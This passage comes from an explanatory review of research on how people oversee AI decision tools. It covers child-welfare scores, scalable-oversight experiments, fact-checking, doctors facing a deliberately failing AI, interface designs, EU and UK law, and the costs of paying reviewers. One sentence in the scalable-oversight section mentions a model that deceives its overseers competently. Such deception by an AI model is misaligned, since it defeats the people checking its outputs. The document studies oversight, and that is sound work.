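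Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that these families did need help, since the county accepted for services more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same range. Workers were also noticeably less likely to investigate cases with overstated scores, but only when those scores were in the highest range.

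The workers had outside information from the call. They could also look up the administrative records that supplied the tool's inputs, and those records were still correct. A screen showing the inputs the tool had used would have shown workers the false zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this might have helped workers discover the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records. A designer who wants reviewers to catch this kind of error should therefore link each input to its source.

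This is better evidence about professionals than the Mars experiments, because the workers were making real decisions about children, but it is weaker evidence that context caused the result. Every worker had the call and the records, so there was no comparison group without them, and the researchers couldn't tell which of the two the workers used. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

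### Judging a model that knows more

Unlike a call worker, who knows what a family's records mean, someone checking a more knowledgeable AI may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that tested simple versions of this problem.

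The questions covered medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with the chatbot GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. They were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time. Half of the participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, although in an exploratory analysis, these participants were right more often than the others when the AI was wrong.

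The participants had no documents to consult, so their only new information came from the AI, but they still sometimes found its mistakes. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which the AI had originally chosen the wrong answer but the participant afterwards gave the right one. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the AI contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from its replies to several questions. In another 20, the AI had switched to the right answer by itself. Catching contradictions would work less well against a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives people competently.

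The second study gave people many more resources. It paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. After seeing GPT-4's answer and its argument, they spent about 20 minutes on each question looking for evidence online. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that was not significant. Neither group beat GPT-4's 75%. The list may not have been very good, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions would help a non-expert.

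These participants could find a great deal of information online that GPT-4 did not look up when it answered. Yet after their research they were more confident in its answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one claim in the AI's argument may have taken this as support for the conclusion, even if another part of the argument was wrong.

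Ten other people answered the questions with online research but no AI, and were right 73% of the time. This suggests that seeing the AI's answer neither raised nor lowered people's accuracy on average. Two of the ten scored almost 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers. The group was small and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, so its results are weak evidence that the AI's answers lowered anyone's accuracy. They do show that the necessary information was available to someone who could find and understand it.

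### A knowledge advantage that shrinks

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that part of this success came from people knowing things the model didn't.

On factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right. In the original data, they sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. This could happen if people answered from memory when they could and otherwise accepted what the model said, but also if they asked more about harder questions, so the evidence is only suggestive. On questions about a text that the model could read in full and the people could not, the number of messages made no difference.

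The strategy works, but its benefit depends on the person knowing answers that the model gets wrong. Suppose a person knows the answers to 10% of the questions, and the model is as accurate on those as on the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time, the person can reach 77.5% by answering those questions themselves and accepting the model's answers to the rest. If the model improves to 95%, the same person reaches only 95.5%, so their contribution shrinks from 2.5 percentage points to 0.5. The contribution disappears if the model correctly answers every question the person can.

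Newer models contain far more general knowledge than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so general knowledge is a poor long-term basis for human oversight. Outside information about a particular case stays useful for longer, because a model can't take account of an operation that is missing from its input. But that advantage also disappears if a hospital connects the AI to the patient's records.

### Evidence without a verdict

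When a reviewer has no outside information, an AI can still help by finding evidence and letting the reviewer draw the conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Participants checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

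The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of runs that agreed. This measure was a good indicator of when the AI might be wrong. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

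The researchers then gave separate groups of people different parts of the AI's work to help them with these harder sentences:

| What people saw | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Helped | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Helped | Harmed |
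| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Helped most | Harmed |
| Opposing arguments for two verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

People with the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. None of the other kinds of help significantly improved overall accuracy. When people saw the reasoning and verdict as well, they were right on 86% of the sentences the AI judged correctly, but did worse than unaided people on those it got wrong.

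The quotations are part of what the AI used to reach its verdict, so this experiment tests whether seeing the AI's inputs helps people judge a case again. It supports Srivastava and colleagues' proposal more directly than their own comparison of context with explanations, because the task was realistic and a separate group saw the evidence without any verdict from the AI. But the AI chose the quotations, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it chose them badly or chose them to mislead.

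In a later round, when people had more practice and the accuracy of unaided individuals on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, the quotations no longer helped on the harder sentences. Seeing all of the AI's work, including its verdict and confidence, made people significantly worse. The study's best result was an overall accuracy of 91.3%, reached when people with quotations handled the harder sentences. The researchers compared this with the 89.3% from the first round, but some of the people had gained experience in between, so the quotations may not account for all of the extra two points.

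Later work found less room for improvement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) extended the approach to a wider range of tasks, where combining human and AI judgements was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of the items, so even choosing the right judgement every time could have added no more than 8.9 points. As *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out, it helps that people and AI make different errors only if there is a way to exploit the difference, and on those tasks simple ways of combining the judgements captured almost none of the possible gain.

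### What context has to do to catch an error

Context helps a reviewer catch an error only if it is relevant to that error and the reviewer understands and uses it. The call workers' context seems to have met all three conditions in many cases. The freelancers had access to the whole internet but often couldn't tell what it implied about a point of law. The INSEAD radiologists could understand a patient's history but paid less attention to it once they saw the AI's prediction.

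Task context helps people catch an AI's errors only when it is relevant to those errors, people look at it, and they understand its importance. A weakness in any one of these limits what the others can achieve. Suppose an AI misreads 100 head scans, and the patients' notes contain something relevant to 30 of those errors. Radiologists would understand its importance in 24 cases, but they open the notes only a third of the time, so they catch 8 errors. If they opened the notes every time, they would catch 24.

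Longer notes might be relevant to more than 30 of the errors, but radiologists might open them less often. A hospital in this position would probably gain more by getting radiologists to read its existing notes, for instance by showing the notes before the AI's answer.

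## Arranging the work so that the reviewer still judges

Showing a radiologist the notes before the AI's answer changes the order of their work and costs the hospital very little. Designers can go further by making reviewers commit to an answer first, having the AI flag a decision without giving its own view, or making its output less detailed. They can also change parts of the job beyond the display, including which cases the reviewer looks at and whether their objections have any effect.

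### Answering first

Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before AI advice was common.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on AI advice with 199 people online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer with a short explanation. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the highest-carbohydrate ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

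In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs:

- People answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they pressed a button.

The researchers expected people to form a view of their own and then check the AI's explanation against it. These are the results for finding the right ingredient to remove:

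| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing (about 67%) than without it (72%). Copying the AI every time would have given an overall accuracy of 75%.

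The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer works better than a pause. Some of the benefit may also have come from people who never pressed the button and so never saw a suggestion that could mislead them.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also tended to handle the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for anyone who has to sell such a system to its users. Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised that group's success on the whole task from 2% to 11%, while the change for everyone else, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. But both groups got much better at finding the ingredient, so the evidence that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking is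 mixed.

### Doctors and a failing AI

A trial with doctors had a much less encouraging result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people, more than a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers said that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then set it to be correct on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

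Half of the doctors saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others listened, gave an answer and their confidence in it, and only then saw the AI's answer. They could replay the recording and change their minds.

The doctors' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than the doctors who judged first did before seeing its answers. So in every block, either the AI alone or doctors alone would have been more accurate than the two together.

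Judging first did not protect doctors from the AI's mistakes. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, doctors who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Since there were only two possible answers, those who judged first ended up giving the AI's wrong answer 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the others.

I'd put less weight on that gap than on the lack of any benefit.

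Each group had 24 doctors, and their scores varied widely, so the 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points. The groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037) but didn't differ significantly overall. The trial is decent evidence that judging first didn't help these doctors and weaker evidence that it made them worse.

Few of the 48 participants realised that anything had gone wrong. Six reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. This was despite an extra clue in the last block, where the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording. A visible failure can prompt people to check, but they cannot tell from the word "normal" alone whether it is correct.

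### Why judging first failed

The unaided answers of the doctors who judged first were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but the doctors' confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led doctors to question themselves instead of the AI. They call this explanation tentative, and tiredness may have contributed, since they had no group that worked through the recordings without an AI. Even so, the study gives more direct evidence that an AI can undermine sound judgement than the earlier experiments on confidence did.

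At first, self-doubt was reasonable for the same reason as deferring to DocBot. A doctor who is right 80% of the time when working alone, and who believes the AI is right 96% of the time, should expect to disagree with it on about 22 recordings in 100 if their errors are independent, and to be wrong on most of those.

Deferring to the AI stops being sensible when disagreements become frequent. In the last block, this doctor would have disagreed with the AI on about eight recordings out of ten. Even someone guessing would disagree with a highly accurate AI only about half the time, so a long run of disagreement at the doctor's rate points to a fault in the AI. The doctors who judged first could have noticed this, but only by keeping count in their heads.

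An interface could keep the count for them or send it to somebody at the hospital, though the trial didn't test either arrangement. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction, because they can track results across many patients. Doctors' first answers would help them do this. If a hospital records only final answers, doctors who have given way to a failing AI will appear to agree with it.

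Another likely reason is that the doctors had no good way to settle a disagreement. In the meal task, someone who disagreed with the AI could look at the photograph again and find the ingredient it had missed. A doctor could only replay the same ambiguous sound, and the AI gave no reason for its answer. Judging first shows reviewers that they disagree with the AI, but they also need a way to find out who is right. Task context could provide one, such as a mention of a murmur in the patient's record. No experiment has tested this explanation, and the two studies differed in many other ways.

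The failure in the trial was also more severe than most real ones, since few tools go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A subtler decline would do less damage but be even harder to notice.

Recording a first answer on every case may use up the time the AI was meant to save. But it also keeps the reviewer practising, which Schlicker and colleagues think may help to preserve diagnostic skill. A hospital might reasonably adopt the procedure for that reason, even if it catches no extra errors in the short run.

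### Pointing to a decision without making it

Reviewers might not need to work hard on every case if the AI can identify the ones that deserve it. An attention signal marks a decision as important and leaves the choice to the person, whereas an action signal specifies what to do.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared two kinds of AI help in an experiment where about 300 chess players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to professionals, played complete games. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

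Players did better with either signal than with none. Action signals helped most at the moment they appeared, but players made more mistakes and took longer once they had to choose their own moves again. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Attention signals improved the flagged move by less, but they also improved the moves that followed.

The researchers' explanation is that being given the move interrupts a player's thinking and reduces their effort. But the move itself may be part of the problem. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out that an optimal action is chosen on the assumption that later actions will also be optimal, which a person may not manage. A chess program might recommend giving up a rook because it has found a forced win six moves later. A player who doesn't see the win, even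 after thinking hard, is left a rook down in a position they don't understand.

The two explanations have different consequences for oversight. How a radiologist reads one head scan doesn't change the next scan, so a loss of effort could carry over but a difficult position can't. An emergency plan is more like chess, because a reviewer who approves its first step may have to improvise later from a situation they would never have chosen.

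Attention signals gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, but weaker players gained less and often needed more explicit help. Attention signals also require time. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot about to collide with another aircraft, who needs an instruction rather than a prompt to reflect.

The chess AI was extremely accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention signals help people catch an AI's errors. These signals don't give the reviewer a wrong answer to copy. But a reviewer may assume that a case without a flag is safe, which would be dangerous when the AI fails to flag a case that needs review.

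A flag also reveals more in a yes-or-no task than in chess. A chess player who learns that a move is critical still has dozens of moves to choose from, whereas a radiologist who learns that a scan needs attention will guess that the tool has detected a bleed. The flag would reveal less if it marked scans that are difficult for the tool to read, such as blurred ones, regardless of the tool's result. Hypothesis-driven support offers more help than a flag, also without making a recommendation, but it is slow.

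### Merging scores into fewer categories

People may misuse the precise scores that some AI systems give. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose grouping such scores into a few categories, divided at carefully chosen thresholds. A loan officer would then see "above 50%" whether the AI had calculated a 60% or a 95% chance that the applicant would repay.

Hiding detail can help a reviewer who makes a systematic mistake, such as counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that half of all loan applicants repay, that the bank gains as much from a loan that is repaid as it loses from one that isn't, and that the AI's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying already reflects everything in the application. The loan officer should approve every applicant whose estimate is above 50%. Instead, the officer reads the application, forms a pessimistic view of it, and treats that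 view as separate evidence by multiplying the AI's odds of repayment by their own.

If the scores above 50% average 75%, the message "above 50%" is worth odds of 3 to 1. Here is what happens to two applicants who both ought to get the loan:

| AI's score | Officer's own odds | With the exact score | With "above 50%" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (odds of 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, reject | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, approve |
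| 95% (odds of 19) | 0.25 | 19 × 0.25 = 4.75, approve | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, reject |

Merging the scores saves the applicant with 60% from rejection but causes the one with 95% to be rejected. Merging improves the officer's record overall if cases like the 60% one are more common. That is plausible here, because an officer who reads the same application as the AI will seldom be very pessimistic about someone the AI rates at 95%.

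Dreyfuss and Hoong put the threshold at the score where somebody who had only the AI to go on would change their decision. If a repaid loan gains the bank *b* and an unpaid one loses it *c*, that is:

Threshold = *c* / (*b* + *c*)

When the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. If an unpaid loan costs three times what a repaid one earns, the threshold is 75%. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that a threshold set this way is close to the best single threshold, provided that moving it slightly has little effect on who follows the message and that the cases where people do follow it are typical of the rest.

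They tested the idea on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience, who judged real past applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. When specialists saw only whether the score was above 50%, they were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than when they saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. Thresholds of 30% and 70% worked less well, so the benefit didn't come from simplicity alone.

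But the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI's score didn't already reflect, so they would have done best to follow it every time. Dreyfuss and Hoong calculate that the 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to this ideal, so always following the AI would have added about 6 more points. Coarsening corrected under-reliance by getting people to follow a good AI more often, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it would help a reviewer catch the AI's mistakes.

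It might even make that harder, because merging scores hides how uncertain the AI is. The radiologist in the earlier example, who takes over the scans that an AI marks as uncertain, couldn't do so if the screen showed only "bleed" or "no bleed". A third category for uncertain scores would preserve that information, and some American mortgage software already sorts applications into those to approve, those to refer to a person and those that are ineligible. The experiment tested only two categories.

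The benefit may not carry over to other work, either. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues found no advantage in merging the AI's scores when online participants checked facts. An organisation should therefore test the thresholds on its own staff before relying on them.

### Too many outputs to judge

Reviewers can judge each case first only if they have time to do so. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience to oversee an AI's marks on 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, which is about 15 seconds per answer.

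Most participants started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. Cognitive forcing is designed to produce this behaviour, but here the approach had no chance of working, and participants found it inefficient and frustrating. One blamed the layout, saying it looked so much like an ordinary exam that "I reverted to old habits".

On reflection, participants preferred to check a selection of answers. They suggested unusual answers, answers with full or no marks, and cases where the AI's mark would make a student fail. Some wanted the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. The selection determines which errors a reviewer can find. One participant, who checked to protect students from failing unfairly, enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group, but that approach would miss marks that were too generous.

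The participants then designed interfaces on paper. Several sorted the answers so that reviewers could start where the AI was least confident. Two groups left out the option to accept or reject each mark, so that reviewers wouldn't feel obliged to go through them all. This would save effort, but nobody could later tell which marks reviewers had checked unless the system also recorded what they had opened.

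Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job design into twelve points for designers to consider. The points cover whether the work is varied and meaningful, whether reviewers understand the AI and their own role, how much freedom and contact with other people they have, and whether the workload is bearable. The workshops didn't measure whether any of this helps reviewers catch errors.

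### Three months of reading chats

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) continued this line of research in a real job, following eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Alongside their teaching, the tutors read anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on at least five a week.

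By the first workshop, after six weeks, the tutors were finding the task repetitive and doubted that it achieved anything. In week nine, the researchers changed the interface:

- Tutors could filter the conversations and choose which to review.
- They could share a conversation with the other tutors.
- They received comments on their own feedback.
- They could save a conversation for later.
- They could send a message to the student.
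- The researchers revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback so far.

The tutors particularly liked the filter, which let them concentrate on conversations they found stimulating, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. But the study had only eight participants, who used the new interface for about three weeks. It had no comparison group and did not count the errors they caught.

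The filter could also make oversight worse. Tutors who choose the interesting conversations leave the dull ones unread, and the assistant may make just as many mistakes in those. Also assigning each tutor a few random conversations would reduce this risk and still let them choose the others.

The tutors' biggest complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback mattered, and better screens didn't solve this. Their feedback mostly didn't matter, since it changed the assistant only once during the study. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the tutors had very little causal power, and an interface can't make up for that.

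The tutors also had no agreed standard for what the assistant should do. One noticed a problem in one chat and then "the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but that someone in charge has to decide what counts as a fault.

They also warn that reviewers who take their ideas about good answers from the assistant will be worse at noticing when its answers are bad. This is a risk in making the work more rewarding, because several tutors enjoyed what they learned from reading the conversations, and it would be easy to design for that.

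The table sets these measures side by side:

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Known or likely cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording an answer before seeing the AI's | Accepting an answer without having formed a view | Conflicting: Buçinca and colleagues found fewer errors followed, Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit for doctors | Time on every case, and a system that users find more complex |
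| Attention signals | Losing the thread after being told what to do | Poulidis and colleagues found better chess moves, both at the flag and afterwards | Needs time and skill, and cases without a flag may look safe |
| Calibrated coarsening | Misusing a good AI's detailed score | Dreyfuss and Hoong found a 4-point gain over the exact score, though a fact-checking study found none | Hides how unsure the AI is |
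| Letting reviewers choose which cases to check | Boredom, and more outputs than anyone can read | Tutors studied by Faas and colleagues valued it, but nobody counted errors | Errors in the unchosen cases go unseen |
| Acting on reviewers' feedback, under an agreed standard | Objections that change nothing, and reviewers who contradict each other | The same tutors asked for it and welcomed the one change they saw | Someone has to set the standard and keep updating the system |

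## Legal duties, incentives and tests of whether oversight works

An organisation can comply with most laws on human review without adopting any of these measures. Those laws require that somebody be able to oversee an AI system, but they don't specify how many of its errors that person should catch.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many that employers and lenders use. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

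- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other laws can waive this for policing and border control.

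These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which probably includes the head-scan tool. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff, so organisations that once had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough now have to take measures to support that understanding.

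Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to this article.

The UK's replacement for its version of Article 22 took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The UK GDPR, still officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision is significant and uses personal data, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the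 person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

A reviewer's involvement can be meaningful in some cases but not others. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's score and profile but rejects another candidate with a click because the score is low. The second decision may count as automated even though a person clicked.

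The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the Act focuses too much on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A warning on the screen might satisfy the duty, but people who know about automation bias can still show it.

### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required oversight to be "meaningful" without defining the term precisely.

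Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Reviewers follow bad advice and override good advice. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised detention rates. Explanations and training don't reliably solve the problem.

Green argues that requiring oversight can make things worse, because it reassures the public about tools that governments should not be using. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing if they also used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it.

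Oversight also shifts blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, both the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system. According to Green, the chief had admitted it was wrong 96% of the time.

How much blame a reviewer deserves depends partly on what they were able to do. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish three arrangements, using a route planner as an example. The driver may only be able to accept or refuse a route, or may choose from several, or may answer questions that shape the route as the planner works. The last arrangement gives people the most chances to notice a problem, but makes the result harder to predict or explain. Chiodo and colleagues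 argue that EU and UK law pays too little attention to these differences when assigning responsibility.

Green's first claim is too strong if it means that reviewers never help. A person and an AI working together often did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, and Green acknowledges that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode mistaken scores more often than other scores. The evidence does support the weaker claim that nobody should assume, without testing, that a reviewer will catch errors. The claim that oversight legitimises bad tools rests on examples of officials using oversight to defend a tool, which don't show how many tools governments would have rejected without that defence.

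### Making institutions prove their case

Green would make institutions responsible for showing that a tool is suitable. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, a government agency would have to justify its use in a written report, which the public or an elected body would then review and approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

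The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, for instance, however accurate it became. For acceptable uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision requires. The algorithm should mostly decide when it is trustworthy and little discretion is needed, while people should decide alone when it is untrustworthy and a lot of discretion is needed. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

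Next, the agency would test people and the algorithm together. It would start with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test the professionals who would use the algorithm. It could adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggested that decisions would improve and that people could do the oversight expected of them. It would keep monitoring after adoption, since the way people use an algorithm can change.

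The proposal's main drawback is delay. If people now get 800 of every 1,000 decisions right and a tool would get 900 right, then during each month of testing and consultation people make 100 more errors per 1,000 decisions than the tool would. Green's default requires evidence from the algorithm's supporters but not from the people who currently decide. This difference is easier to defend for a prison sentence, where people disagree about what a good decision is, than for a head scan, which usually has a correct reading.

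### Replies that keep the reviewer

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, accepts much of this criticism but still wants human oversight as one safeguard among several. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which is guidance and not a legal interpretation, attributes many failures to reviewers' working conditions. In Poland, for example, employment advisers could officially override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they were overworked, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The failure of oversight there doesn't show that the advisers couldn't spot mistakes.

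The guidance therefore recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time, authority and training, including practice on cases where the system failed. It also recommends regular outside audits. After a failure, investigators should ask why the procedures left a reviewer with too many alerts, not only why that person missed one.

This is a good answer where an organisation wants its reviewers to succeed, but it is less convincing where the organisation's own goals cause the harm. The EDPS cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that was not. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

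Johann Laux, whose proposals the guidance summarises, addresses this problem by assuming that reviewers may be biased, self-interested or wrong. Organisations would have to justify using the system, as Green also proposes, and publish the results of testing their oversight. Overseers would serve for limited periods, have narrowly defined powers, and share decisions with others. People affected by a decision could challenge it in court.

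Sharing decisions helps most when people judge separately. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 60% of wrong outputs, and either can reject an output. Together they catch 84% if their mistakes are independent, but only 60% if the second just confirms whatever the first decided. Two independent reviewers also reject more correct outputs. If each rejects 5% of them, together they reject almost 10%.

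Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight also depends on reviewers' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected. An AI that appears certain may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for advice. This is plausible and fits the film-trivia experiments, where people shown an AI's answer rarely admitted that they didn't know.

### Why attention costs more when errors are rare

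An organisation may want careful reviewers but be unwilling to pay for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which motivating someone to check an AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

An employer can't easily tell whether a reviewer studied a scan or just clicked "accept", and it may only find out later whether an error got through. If it pays a bonus whenever no error comes to light, a reviewer who never checks will still collect it almost every time, because the AI is usually right. Checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus only slightly, so the bonus has to be large to make checking worth the effort.

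Here is a simple version with invented figures. Careful checking costs the radiologist $2 worth of effort per scan and catches 80% of the AI's errors. A radiologist who doesn't check catches none. Every missed error eventually comes to light and costs the hospital $25,000. The hospital can withhold the bonus but can't fine anyone, and it pays no other wages. If the AI's error rate is *p*, checking raises the chance of getting the bonus by 0.8*p*, so:

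Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile = $2 / (0.8*p*)

The hospital pays this bonus on at least 98% of scans. These are its average costs per scan:

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed | Losses that checking prevents | Total cost with a careful reviewer | Total cost with the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $25 | $2,000 | $525 | $2,500 |
| 3% | $83 | $600 | $233 | $750 |
| 1% | $250 | $200 | $300 | $250 |

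With the best AI, the hospital would spend $250 to prevent $200 of losses, so it would do better to stop paying for checks, even though the checking itself takes only $2 worth of effort. The hospital would be slightly better off with the 3% AI and a careful reviewer than with the 1% AI. Two of the choices Wharton expects rational managers to consider are relying entirely on the AI and choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

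The example assumes that money is people's only reason to check. Many radiologists would check from a sense of professional duty, although Wharton doubts that such norms are enough when errors are rare. Bonuses may also fail to make people more attentive. The one Beck and colleagues offered made no meaningful difference to how well people checked emissions figures.

The problem is much smaller when errors are predictable. If the 1% AI made all its errors on a recognisable tenth of scans, its error rate on those would be 10%. The hospital could pay the $25 bonus on those scans alone, at an average cost of about $2.50 per scan across all scans.

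The hospital could also plant known errors in 2% of scans and pay $125 for each one caught. A careful radiologist would then earn an average of $2 per scan, just enough to cover the effort. That is far less than $250, though preparing the test cases would also cost money. A bonus for catching errors would also reward a radiologist who rejected everything, so the hospital would have to count wrongly rejected outputs as well.

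### Three reviewers with the same override rate

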